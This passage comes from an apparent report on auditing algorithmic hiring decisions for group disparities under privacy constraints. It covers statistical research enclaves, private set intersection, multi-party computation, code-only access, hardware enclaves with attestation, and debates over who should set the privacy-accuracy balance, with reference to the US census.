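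Output checkers can't inspect a neural network the way they inspect a table. Even a small network with 50 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units has 5,201 parameters. If each counted as an estimate, the network alone would exceed the Bureau's limit of 5,000. None of the parameters corresponds to an identifiable group whose members a checker could count.

The host can test the model for leaks by attacking it before release, but passing the test shows only that those attacks failed. It can also train the model with differential privacy, but this may reduce accuracy most for small groups. The simplest solution is to keep the model inside the enclave and release only its results. This is enough for most audits, because the auditor wants to describe the company's model and doesn't need to distribute a new one.

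### Looking for causes inside

The enclave is most useful to the auditor for finding out why the subgroup does badly. Suppose she reads the 40 records and sees that 24 people have foreign qualifications, which the model treats as missing. The model selected 2 of those 24, but 8 of the other 16. The qualifications look like the cause, though 40 people are too few to be sure.

She can then look for the same problem among all applicants. If 300 people have a qualification that the model treats as missing, and it selected 36 of them, she can publish the 12% selection rate under the Bureau's rules. The company can then fix the fault she found through the subgroup without anyone learning what happened to a particular member of it.

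She has to plan for such discoveries because the Census Bureau does not release results outside a project's approved scope. It rarely expands the scope, and never more than twice. A proposal that mentions only groups A and B could leave her with a finding about qualifications that she can't take out of the enclave, so she should include the search for harmed groups in the proposal from the start.

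### Findings that stay inside

If the problem affects only the 40, the auditor can ask to release the direction of the difference and whether it is statistically significant, without the numbers. The Bureau reviews such results faster. The subgroup's selection rate is lower than group A's, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 tries, so she could report a significant difference.

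Whether the difference from the rest of group B is significant depends on the test. One standard test gives a probability of 5.04%, just above the usual 5% cut-off, and another gives 2.7%. A reader who sees only "significant" or "not significant" would not know how close the result was, and the auditor could pick the test that suits her. She should therefore name the test in her proposal.

Unlike the public, a regulator with the power to demand records could act on a confidential report that the model selected 10 of 40. The report would be reason enough to obtain the company's records and repeat the calculation. In the American centres, though, the auditor could not give the regulator that report, because she may not discuss uncleared results with anyone outside and the law forbids using the census records for regulation.

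Using an enclave's results in court is harder, because the company is entitled to challenge the evidence against it. The judge could let an expert for each side examine the records under a secrecy order, but only if the enclave's rules allow it, and the Census Bureau's do not. Once the Bureau has cleared a result and the auditor has published it, a court can read it like any other research, but the company's expert would need a separate approved project to check the underlying records.

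A finding is of little use as evidence if nobody outside the enclave may see it, so the host of an enclave meant for audits would need legal authority from the start to share findings. A second analyst would also need a way to repeat the work. Both problems are easier to solve where the enclave holds only the company's own data, since census secrecy law would not apply.

### Bringing a company's model inside

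The American centres were built for analysing records, not for running commercial AI systems. Researchers cannot upload files themselves. Bureau staff do it for them, and the owner of any proprietary data must first sign an agreement. The centres provide common statistical software, including Python and R, and researchers have to justify and pay for anything else. The centres have no internet connection, so an auditor inside cannot query a model that runs on the company's servers.

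She can get around this by collecting the model's decisions outside the enclave and bringing in only those, which is enough to measure the gap between groups. For experiments, she could submit 20 altered versions of each of the 10,000 applications and bring in all 200,000 answers. But she would have to choose the alterations before seeing the linked records. If she then discovered the problem with foreign qualifications, she would have to leave, query the model again and request another upload, and the company might have changed the model in the meantime.

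An enclave designed for audits could hold a fixed copy of the model along with the records. The company would then have to trust the host with its trade secrets, and the auditor would need proof that the copy matched the model in use.

### Misuse by approved people

There is little public evidence on how often approved researchers break the rules. The Census Bureau requires them to report any suspected breach immediately, but a researcher who deliberately stole data would not report it, and few people would notice if a researcher looked up a neighbour.

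Vetting does not always stop approved people from leaking data, as a case from outside the research centres shows. In 2024 an American court sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service, to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to news organisations. He had authorised access to the records, and the threat of prison did not deter him.

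A terminal without a hard drive or internet connection would have made copying so many files much harder. It can't stop someone from memorising a record or photographing the screen. The Bureau allows phones in the room, though not calls or internet use. An enclave is therefore better at preventing the theft of a whole dataset than the exposure of one person. Giving an auditor only the columns she needs, without names, limits the risk to individuals.

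### Who gets in, and how quickly

Most users of the American centres come from large research universities. America's DataHub (2023), a research consortium, proposed a pilot project to reach other users, citing "known cost barriers". Freelance journalists have no institution to sponsor them. Reporters based in Europe, including many who have investigated welfare algorithms there, could not meet the residence rule. A local campaign group would struggle to pay $25,000 to link one file.

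These barriers have mattered more since the 2026 ban on noise. APDU warns that as published tables lose detail, costly restricted access will be the only alternative. It also warns that rural communities often have no centre nearby and no staff to send. The ban exempts outside researchers' work in the centres, so the U.S. Census Bureau can still require noise in those researchers' results about small areas.

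Access also depends on the agencies' budgets. Four of the 16 agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended all but six of its datasets in July and cancelled nearly all the projects that were using the others, including ones already under way. An auditor who had met every requirement for access could still have lost the data partway through an audit. By mid-2026 several statistical agencies were hiring again but still had substantially fewer staff than in early 2025, according to the American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026).

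Agencies have tried to make access easier. The standard application process replaced separate procedures at each agency and had received 1,191 applications by the end of 2025. The agencies are also considering sharing services such as background checks and output checking. Some researchers can now work remotely, but the U.S. Census Bureau requires newcomers to start in a centre and doesn't allow remote work from abroad or on projects that use tax data. Remote access reduces travel but does little to help people who can't get approval.

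The kind of automation that Stanley and Totty suggest for validation servers could also make output checking faster. Software can easily count the people behind each figure and compare a request with everything already released. It would also have to detect when a regression reveals a forbidden table, and until it can do this reliably, a person still needs to check the results for small groups.

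## Computing on data that the auditor never sees

An auditor in a research enclave reads real people's records, so the host has to vet her, supervise her and check what she takes away. Other methods give her results calculated from the records without showing her the records. They also let two organisations combine their data when neither is allowed to give its data to the other.

### Hidden inputs and revealing results

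In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues distinguish two kinds of protection. Input privacy lets someone process data without being able to read it, while output privacy prevents whoever receives the result from working back to the data. They compare input privacy to the envelope around a letter and output privacy to leaving sensitive details out of the letter.

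A method can limit what results reveal without hiding the underlying data from the people who process it, or the reverse. In the 2020 census, the noise added to the published tables limited what readers could learn from them, but Census Bureau staff could still read the original answers. Conversely, if two organisations computed on perfectly encrypted data and found that a model had rejected all 40 members of a subgroup, neither would see the other's records, but the result would still reveal every member's outcome.

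### A private join at the Census Bureau

In January 2025, xD, a US Census Bureau team that tries out new technologies, presented a way to test a model whose owner has no data on race. The bureau's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) describes the method. One party holds a list of people in a group. The other holds a list of people, each marked 1 if the model's decision about them was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A private join compares the two encrypted lists and returns only the number of people on both, N, and the sum of their values, K. The model's accuracy for the group is K/N.

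*Official Statistics for Responsible AI* (Lazovich, Walton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The group list contains persons 1, 2 and 3. The model's list contains persons 2, 3 and 901, and the model was right only about person 2. The join returns the number of people on both lists (N = 2) and the number of those the model was right about (K = 1), so the accuracy is 50%.

In the invented audit, a statistical agency could hold the groups and the company the decisions, with a 1 for each selected applicant. K/N would then be the selection rate. xD used a protocol from Google, which developed it to measure how many people bought something after seeing an advert. Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, set out the steps, which for group B would be:

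1. The agency converts each group B member's identifier into a number and raises it to a secret power, a. It shuffles the results and sends them to the company, which cannot work back to the identifiers.
2. The company raises these numbers to its own secret power, b, shuffles them and sends them back. It also raises its 10,000 applicants' numbers to the power b, encrypts each applicant's 1 or 0, and sends the agency these pairs in shuffled order.
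3. The agency raises the applicants' numbers to the power a. It can now compare the two lists, and it finds 2,000 matches.
4. The agency adds up the 2,000 encrypted decisions, which this type of encryption allows it to do without reading them, and sends the company the encrypted total.
5. The company decrypts the total, 800, and divides it by 2,000 to get 40%.

The lists match because the order of the powers makes no difference: (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. If h is 5, a is 2 and b is 3, both sides equal 15,625. Real systems use far larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to undo the power without the key. Because of the shuffling, neither side can tell which people matched. In the Dutch student-grant audit, by contrast, DUO had to send its students' details to Statistics Netherlands.

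The agency repeats the join for each group. The table shows the selection and accuracy results under the two earlier assumptions about how many people in group B were qualified.

| Agency's list | Matches | Selected | Selection rate | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 6,400 | 80% |
| Group B, if 800 were qualified | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 1,680 | 84% |
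| Group B, if 1,000 were qualified | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 1,480 | 74% |

xD's demonstration measured accuracy, which is a poor guide to fairness by itself. If 800 people in group B were qualified, the model is more accurate for B than for A even though it selects B less often. The protocol can add up several values per person, so the company could also mark who was qualified and which of those people were rejected. The join would return totals of 800 and 160 for group B, which gives a false negative rate of 20%.

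The computing is cheap. Ion and colleagues compared two lists of 100,000 people in about 12 minutes on a single processor core, for less than a tenth of a cent. Identifying people is harder than the computing, because the protocol assumes both lists already use the same identifier for each person. As in the credit-score study, people who can't be linked drop out of the analysis, and in a private join nobody can inspect their records to see how they differ from those who were linked.

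xD never got as far as this problem. It ran the protocol on a public dataset of race and ethnicity, according to Lazovich (2024), in *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection*. The long-term aim was a service called "Demographic Disparities as a Service", through which trusted partners could compare their encrypted data with the Bureau's demographic groups. In February 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025) described the engineering and promised another article. In June 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau's list of xD news still ended with that February article and mentioned no such service, though the team's code remains public. The demonstration showed that the protocol runs on government servers, but nobody has yet used it there to audit a real model with confidential census records.

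### What exact results give away

*Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, a conference talk by Walton and Lazovich (2024), listed "exact calculation" as the advantage of a private join and privacy attacks as one of its disadvantages. The attacks are possible because the results are exact. Suppose the company runs the join with all 10,000 applicants and gets 2,000 matches with group B. If it then leaves out one applicant and gets 1,999, it learns that she belongs to group B, which it was not supposed to find out. Encryption cannot stop this kind of subtraction, which also exposes people in published tables.

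*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) shows that someone who carefully chooses the lists for a private join can learn about many people from a limited number of runs, and faster from counts and sums together than from counts alone. The paper recommends combining private joins with other protections.

One option is to set a minimum group size. Ion and colleagues describe a version of the protocol that lets a party stop before calculating the sum if too few people match. This blocks a list containing one person, but it doesn't prevent the subtraction. A minimum of 50 would also stop the auditor from testing the subgroup of 40.

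A limit on the number of runs works better, since an audit needs only a few. The limit has to cover everyone who uses the agency's data, or two companies with overlapping lists of applicants could compare their results. Both sides should also fix their lists before the first run, so that the company cannot drop an applicant later. They could deposit a digital fingerprint of each list with an independent party, who could then detect a change.

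The agency can also add noise (an encrypted random number) to the total before returning it, so the company never sees the exact sum. It would have to add noise to the number of matches too, because that number revealed the applicant's group. For groups of thousands, the noise would make the auditor's results only slightly less accurate. An American service might not have this option, though, because the 2026 order bans noise in the Census Bureau's new statistical products.

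None of these remedies helps if a party lies about its data. The protocol assumes that both sides follow its steps, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. A company that wanted to look fair could change some rejections to selections before encrypting them, and the agency would not notice. In the standard version the company also receives the total, so the auditor would have to trust the company to report it accurately. Ion and colleagues describe a reversed version in which the party with the group list receives the total, which suits an outside audit better.

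### Encrypted tests in use

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses private joins to test its own ranking systems. About 6% of its American members have volunteered their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates the probability of each race or ethnicity from surname and location. One team holds these probabilities and another holds the results of the ranking system. The encryption lets the first team weight each member's result by multiplying it by these probabilities, without being able to read the result.

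The researchers say that encryption does not protect members against inferences from repeated runs, so LinkedIn adds other safeguards. It randomly changes about 5% of the volunteered answers, requires legal approval and a minimum number of people for each test, and deletes the individual data afterwards. The random changes correspond to an epsilon of 4.5, which lets the odds about a person's answer change by a factor of about 90. The researchers put this value at the upper end of what specialists consider strong protection by itself, and they use it only alongside the other safeguards.

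LinkedIn found no statistically significant racial disparity in either of the two systems it reports on, but this is limited evidence of fairness. Race estimates that divide a person's probability among several groups tend to shrink the measured gap, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge. LinkedIn also counts a difference as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than the usual test. For example, if a model selected 50% of 250 people in one group and 40% of 250 in another, the 95% intervals would overlap, but the usual test would find a significant gap.

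The secrecy also made problems harder to find. In one test, every group's score was below 80% of the system's overall score. Osoba and colleagues think this was most likely because they had to leave out members abroad and in some American states. To check the encrypted calculation, they ran it on artificial data with known answers, and it was accurate to within 0.0003. Testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary program.

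Both LinkedIn teams work for the same company, so their arrangement is not an outside audit. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, bring in an independent body. They designed their system with a European job platform that has more than 10 million candidates. Candidates give the independent body their sensitive attributes, which the platform never sees. The body and the platform then calculate the gaps together by multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from data that they keep secret from each other.

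One common technique splits every number into random parts. A decision of 1 might become 58 and −57, which go to different servers. Each server adds up its own parts for group B. If the totals are 61,204 and −60,404, they add up to 800, but neither server can learn anything from its own total. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses multi-party computation to measure pay gaps without any employer revealing its payroll.

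He and colleagues want the independent body to ask candidates for consent only after they have their results, so that they feel less pressure to agree. This can reduce accuracy, because selected and rejected candidates may reply at different rates, as in the earlier example of the auditor's letter. An encrypted calculation would reproduce the resulting error exactly.

### Sending a program to the data

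Under code-only access, the auditor writes a program, the data holder runs it on the real records, and she receives the results that a checker approves. She usually also gets dummy data, which are good only for testing the program. A validation server works similarly, but the researcher starts from synthetic data that she might mistake for evidence.

OpenSAFELY, a platform that Oxford's Bennett Institute built during the COVID-19 pandemic, lets researchers analyse the records of family doctors in England without seeing them. A researcher submits a program, which runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of electronic health records to the National Health Service. She can view the resulting tables and graphs in a secure area and ask for some to be released. According to OpenSAFELY's documentation, output checkers then make sure that the results are safe and fit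 the approved project. The Bennett Institute (2025) notes that many results never leave the secure area.

NHS England, which runs England's health service, approves every user and project. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025) reports that two doctors' organisations and the privacy campaign medConfidential support the arrangement, although they had raised concerns about other plans for national access to these records.

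During the pandemic, researchers used OpenSAFELY to study who was most at risk from COVID-19 and how well the vaccination campaign was reaching people. They analysed the records of 17 million patients, and the University of Oxford says the work shaped national policy on shielding, which advised vulnerable people to stay at home. The official COVID-19 inquiry named the platform in an April 2026 report, according to the Bennett Institute's *Essential infrastructure* (2026). The platform also began accepting applications for research on other health topics in 2026. Its record is good evidence that researchers with code-only access can answer questions about differences between large groups, which is the kind of question most auditors ask.

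OpenSAFELY publishes a log of all activity that uses real patient data, with links to the code. In an audit, such a log would show whether the auditor had tried twenty analyses and reported only the most striking one. It would also reveal to the audited company which groups she was testing, so the host should publish it only after she has her results.

Code-only access makes it harder to find something unexpected. In the research enclave, the auditor discovered the problem with foreign qualifications by reading the subgroup's records. Here she would have to write a program that counts the missing values in every column for every group, and a checker might withhold the small counts. Dummy data would not alert her to the problem, because the people who made them would not have known to include it.

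### A trial at Dailymotion

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried code-only access on recommendation algorithms. The trial was part of the Christchurch Call, an effort to fight extremist content online that governments and technology companies launched after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Four outside researchers sent programs to LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, and received results with added noise. According to the British government's page on the trial, *OpenMined*, the data owner chose the privacy budget.

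*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one of the questions, whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Researchers proposed a test and sent the company their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

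The trial is better evidence about the procedure than about the algorithm. Dailymotion supplied the data and could have refused the question, which had little to do with extremism. OpenMined concluded that privacy and trade secrets are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, but wrote on the same page that the software was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner point out that the owner had the right to reject any question in every use of the system so far.

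The researchers also had to trust that the company ran their program unchanged. Special hardware can let an auditor check this, an ability that Bluemke and colleagues call "output verification."

### Hardware enclaves and remote attestation

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data and code hidden from the machine's owner while they run. Remote attestation lets people elsewhere check which program is running inside. In the invented audit, the procedure could be:

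1. The company, the statistical agency and the auditor agree on a program that counts decisions by group, and each records its digital fingerprint.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that is built into the hardware.
3. The company and the agency check the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, they send their data in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
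4. The enclave runs the program, releases the counts and deletes everything else.

A private join returns only counts and sums, but an enclave can run almost any program. It could hold the company's model as well as the records, so the auditor could test altered applications without the model leaving the enclave. Like a private join, though, an enclave does not provide output privacy. If the approved program reports exact figures for the subgroup, the enclave will release them, so someone still has to check the results for disclosure.

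In 2024 OpenMined tested an enclave with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The aim was to let the institute test a model without showing Anthropic its questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both sides used public stand-ins for the trial, which involved no personal records or real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the model was GPT-2, an open model from 2019, and that the test data were five rows from a public set of biology questions.

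A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations read and signed the code, and the enclave then ran it. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computing. Reaching agreement took most of the time, and would probably take far longer if the model and the questions were secret. Anthropic could see the institute's test code, and the outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would often want to hide.

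Anyone relying on an enclave must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the service that checks the chip's signature. In the trial, NVIDIA and Microsoft ran these services, though Trask and colleagues say anyone could. The parties also have to read the program carefully, because attestation proves that the enclave runs the approved code, but not that the code is harmless. Researchers have broken the protection of earlier enclaves, for instance by observing side effects of the computation or disturbing the hardware. Large models need many chips, and communication between the chips could also leak information.

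Enclaves can now handle much larger models. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used one in 2026 to examine GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the protection slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use, and by about a third with a tool that recorded its internal workings. They attribute most of the extra delay to how the tool runs the model, which they think engineers can partly fix. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in the result. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so this work too demonstrated speed and procedure with no company secrets at stake.

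McCann-Sayles and Verma say that attestation assures auditors they are testing the correct weights. Attestation can prove that the enclave holds the agreed file, but the company could still use a different model for its customers. The company could also supply false decisions, and the enclave would still count them correctly.

The auditor can check for this using the applicants' own records. To erase the gap in the invented audit, the company would have to relabel 200 of group B's 1,200 rejected applicants as selected. Suppose the agency asked 50 randomly chosen members of group B to send the auditor their decision letters, and all of them did. About five letters would contradict the company's file, and the chance of finding no contradictions is about 0.5%. The program could compare the letters with the file inside the enclave and report only the number of mismatches.

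## Who may grant access and who sets the balance between accuracy and privacy

An auditor can detect that a company has falsified its file, but she cannot calculate how exact her published results should be. Someone has to choose an epsilon, a rounding rule or a minimum group size, and someone has to decide whether she gets data at all. One argument is that the audited organisation should not choose how the data are protected. Another is that statistical agencies should take no part in audits.

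### The case against letting the organisation choose

The argument against the organisation has three premises:

1. How much accuracy to give up for privacy is a choice of values.
2. An audited organisation gains when its figures blur the gaps between groups.
3. Nobody who gains from one answer should make a choice of values on other people's behalf.

If all three are true, the organisation should choose neither the method of protection nor its settings.

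To see why values come into it, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model selected or rejected a certain applicant. A regulator could cap the confidence that the published figures may give this reader. For a cap of c, the privacy budget is

ε = ln(c/(1 − c)).

The table shows how much noise results from each of four caps in the invented audit if the organisation publishes a single table. The noise is the standard deviation of the selection rate.

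| Highest confidence allowed | Epsilon | Noise, subgroup of 40 | Noise, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 18 points | 0.35 points |
| 60% | 0.4 | 9 points | 0.17 points |
| 73% | 1 | 3.5 points | 0.07 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.6 points | 0.03 points |

A statistician can fill in this table but has no special authority to pick a row. With a cap of 55%, the noise is larger than the 15-point difference between the subgroup and group B as a whole. With a cap of 90%, the difference is much clearer, but a neighbour could become nearly certain that the model rejected a particular person. A leak would expose the 40 members of the subgroup, and an undetected fault would harm the same people.

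Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) similarly treats how much risk is acceptable, and who bears it, as policy questions, and which method reaches a given level of protection with the least damage to the data as a statistical one. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) adds that a public body's privacy budget has to reflect public opinion on both privacy and usefulness, and should depend on how sensitive the data are and how much the publisher trusts the users.

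Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that the difficulty blamed on choosing epsilon comes from estimating privacy risk in context, which any rigorous method has to do. This seems right, and it extends the first premise to methods that don't add noise. An organisation that rounds to the nearest 10 instead of the nearest 5 makes the same kind of choice as one that sets epsilon, but without quantifying the risk.

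### When blurring helps the organisation

Only some organisations gain from blurred figures. Suppose the company in the invented audit chooses an epsilon of 0.01 and presents it as unusually strong privacy. The margin of error on the gap between A and B would grow to about 15 points either way, so the real gap of 10 points would no longer be statistically significant. But noise can also exaggerate a gap. If the model treated both groups equally, then about 7% of the time the same setting would show group B at least 10 points behind. A company with a fair model therefore has good reason to want exact figures.

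This weakens the premise less than it might seem to, because the company can usually look at its own records first, then ask for more precision if they are flattering and more privacy if they are not. Outsiders would wonder whether even an honest company had done this.

Auditors shouldn't set the balance alone either, because they have an interest in it. A striking result about a small group makes a better story or a stronger lawsuit.

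### Liability and skill

The organisation can object that it bears the legal risk. Under EU data protection law, fines for serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a regulator orders an epsilon of 1 and a reader then works out that the model rejected his neighbour, it would be unfair to fine the organisation for the regulator's choice.

If someone other than the company chooses the privacy setting, the law can move liability to whoever makes that choice. A company that applied the required setting correctly would not be liable for what the setting let through, though it would still be liable for security failures such as a stolen laptop. The company should also get a hearing, since it may know that one office had a single applicant of a certain origin, who could be identified. But liability is a reason not to give the company the final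 say, because it could be sued if the data leak or if they reveal discrimination, and publishing less protects it from both.

A more serious worry is that regulators may lack the skill. Even the US Census Bureau, with some of the world's leading specialists, added so much noise that some of its own quality measures were useless. A small equality body would probably make worse mistakes, though most employers don't have a privacy statistician either. But the regulator only needs to choose a row from a table like the one above, and it can hire someone independent of the company to draw up the table and carry out the choice.

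### How users took the census decision

The Census Bureau had no stake in hiding gaps between groups, but its choice of epsilon still caused years of conflict. It raised epsilon more than fourfold after complaints about accuracy, which looks more like bargaining than calculation. At the statisticians' conference in August 2026, Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, called epsilon "one of those masked decisions" that pass for technical ones. Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau told the same session that finding the balance between accuracy and privacy is "inherently a policy decision".

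Hart complains that Bureau staff long presented the choice as technical, though they did ask for users' views. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy 2026), an essay first published in 2022 and based on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews, describes how the Bureau asked users in 2018 which data they needed so that it could decide which data to keep most accurate. Users replied that they needed all of it. Many seemed unaware that the Bureau had been deliberately altering census data since 1990, and took the request as a sign that it was about to take their data away.

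The Bureau then published its program code and trial data, though most users wanted only the trial data. It also held webinars, sent newsletters and consulted tribal governments. According to boyd and Sarathy, these efforts increased the hostility. Bureau leaders believed they were being as open as they could, while many users thought the Bureau was being deliberately opaque and would not listen.

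Part of the trouble was that users could not measure how much accuracy they would lose. The Bureau had run the new method on its confidential 2010 file, but outsiders could compare the results only with the published 2010 figures, which swapping had already changed. Whenever outsiders found an error, the Bureau could answer that some of it came from the old method, and they could not check. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau plans to include a simulated version of the confidential file in its 2027 trial data, so that outsiders can test both accuracy and protection.

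An audit could borrow this idea with little effort. Before anyone touches the real records, the two sides could apply the proposed protection to artificial applicants with a known 10-point gap and a known subgroup, then check whether each can still be detected. The people affected could then see what the protection hides and argue about that. Consultation like the Bureau's in 2018 instead asks them to rank their needs before they understand the options.

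### The census in court

Lawsuits have not settled how to balance accuracy and privacy. Alabama challenged the new method in 2021, and experts testified on both sides. Some compared the trial data with the swapped figures and reached different results from the government's. According to boyd and Sarathy, the district court avoided the technical dispute and ruled for the government on procedural grounds. The case was dismissed that September.

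In September 2025, America First Legal, a law firm co-founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, filed a later suit in a federal court in Florida. The firm claimed that differential privacy and imputation had deprived the state of two seats in Congress. Through imputation, the Bureau adds people to the count when it has good reason to think they exist but could not get their details. The complaint about differential privacy was weak because the Bureau had added no noise to state populations, which determine how many seats each state gets. The statistician Cory McCartan, who analysed the figures for opponents of the suit, told The Center Square that differential privacy had not changed any state's number of seats.

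Three judges dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later and dropped the claim about differential privacy. On 7 July the judges dismissed that one as well, this time for lack of standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. (A plaintiff has standing only if she can show an injury that the court could remedy.)

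The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In October, the Department of Justice filed its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, asking the justices to uphold the dismissal. The appeal concerns imputation, standing and the deadline, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not decide whether the noise was lawful. The case was listed for the justices' conference of 13 November, and the docket showed no ruling by 28 November (*University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, 2026).

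Standing would be even harder to establish for someone challenging the privacy protection in an audit. A member of the subgroup would have to show that blurred figures had injured her, but the blurring keeps her from knowing how the model treated her group. Any challenge to a privacy setting therefore has to come before publication.

### How independent a statistical agency is

A statistical agency seems well suited to set the balance between accuracy and privacy because it has the skill and no stake in the audited company. But the 2026 ban on noise raises doubts about how freely an agency can choose.

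The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* says that a federal regulation generally requires departments to allow their statistical agencies appropriate autonomy over data quality and standards. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*, a commentary on the same regulation, goes further and says the rule lets agencies control their own methods and release dates and stops departments from requiring outside clearance of statistical products. Yet the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, signed the order that bans noise. The Department of Commerce order also tells the Bureau's director to review the law on each product "in conjunction with the Office of the General Counsel", the department's lawyers.

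Defenders of the order consider it a legitimate decision about values. The Data Foundation, which takes no position on whether the order should stand, sees it as a judgement about how much alteration of published figures is acceptable, and thinks accountable officials may make that judgement. It concedes that the line between such judgements and technical questions is unclear, because the law also tells the agencies to determine their own methods. At least three speakers at the August conference said the order had gone beyond values into technical questions. According to Brookings, Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

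The speakers' argument is stronger. If the department had only wanted to set the balance between accuracy and privacy, it could have fixed a minimum accuracy or a maximum risk and let the staff find the best method. Instead it ruled out a whole family of methods, even where adding noise would give more accurate figures than rounding for the same protection. It also held no public comment period, so the users who had felt unheard in 2018 had even less say in 2026.

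A statistical agency is independent enough to set the level of privacy protection for an audit of a bank, but perhaps not for an audit of another part of the same government, as in the Swedish and Dutch cases. A minister who dislikes such an audit may be able to change the agency's rules, so a court or a supervisory body with its own legal mandate, such as Sweden's ISF, would be safer.

### The case against involving statistical agencies

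Some people think agencies should not take part in audits at all, even just to supply data on race or origin. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Statistical agencies promise people that their answers will serve only statistics.
2. An audit may end in legal action against a named organisation.
3. An agency that helps with such an action breaks its promise.

The promise has a firm basis in American law. Title 13, which governs the Census Bureau, forbids staff to use a person's information for "any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". CIPSEA, the federal confidentiality law covering statistical agencies in general, defines a statistical purpose as "the description, estimation or analysis of the characteristics of groups" that does not identify the people or organisations in them. The definition excludes any regulatory, law-enforcement or other use that "affects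 the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent".

*The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (Hawes, Eltinge and colleagues, 2026) traces where this wording came from. All five authors are current or former Census Bureau staff. In 1910 President Taft promised that answering the census could harm nobody. Over the next two decades, the authorities nevertheless used census records in draft evasion and deportation cases. A 1929 law limited the records to statistical purposes, and a year later the attorney general relied on it to refuse another federal agency's request for names. In 1942 Congress lifted the protection, and the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living around Washington. Congress restored confidentiality after the war.

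### The reply that only group totals leave

Supporters of agency involvement can answer that an audit does not break the agency's promise of confidentiality. The agency releases only group totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for the student-grant audit, so nobody outside the agency learns any applicant's race.

The wording of CIPSEA gives this reply some support, because it protects the "respondent", the person who answered the survey. In the invented audit, the respondents are the applicants, and the legal action would be against the company that judged them. A lawsuit over the 10-point gap would not harm any applicant and may well help some of them.

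Title 13 is harder to satisfy. People reported their race for the purposes of the census, and testing one employer's software is arguably a different purpose, even if the result is a table. The Bureau takes the strict view in its rules for its research centres, which prohibit legal and regulatory uses. A company that answers the Bureau's business surveys is also a respondent, so the Bureau would have to keep anything it learned from those surveys out of the audit.

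Group totals can also harm people. Before the Bureau handed over any names in 1942, one of its statisticians produced counts of Japanese Americans in California by tract and block, which the war agencies used to decide where to round people up. As far as Hawes and colleagues can tell, no individual's record left the Bureau for this purpose. According to boyd and Sarathy, the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security special tables on Arab Americans after the 2000 census, and privacy advocates protested.

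The wartime counts and an audit table differ in whom they can hurt. The government could use the counts to find members of a minority, whereas an audit table describes what a company did to them. A rule that "only totals leave" would allow both. A better rule would also bar totals that anyone could use against the people counted. It would allow a table of selections for group B but might bar a breakdown of the subgroup by office.

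### What an audit might do to public trust

Statistical agencies need people to answer their surveys. According to Hawes and colleagues, response rates to federal surveys have dropped sharply over the past two decades, and the share of Americans who trusted the federal government most or all of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 23% in 2024. Federal News Network's *OMB regulation sets standards for ‘trustworthy’ government statistics* describes an American Statistical Association report that also links the two declines and warns that agencies lack "professional autonomy" from their departments.

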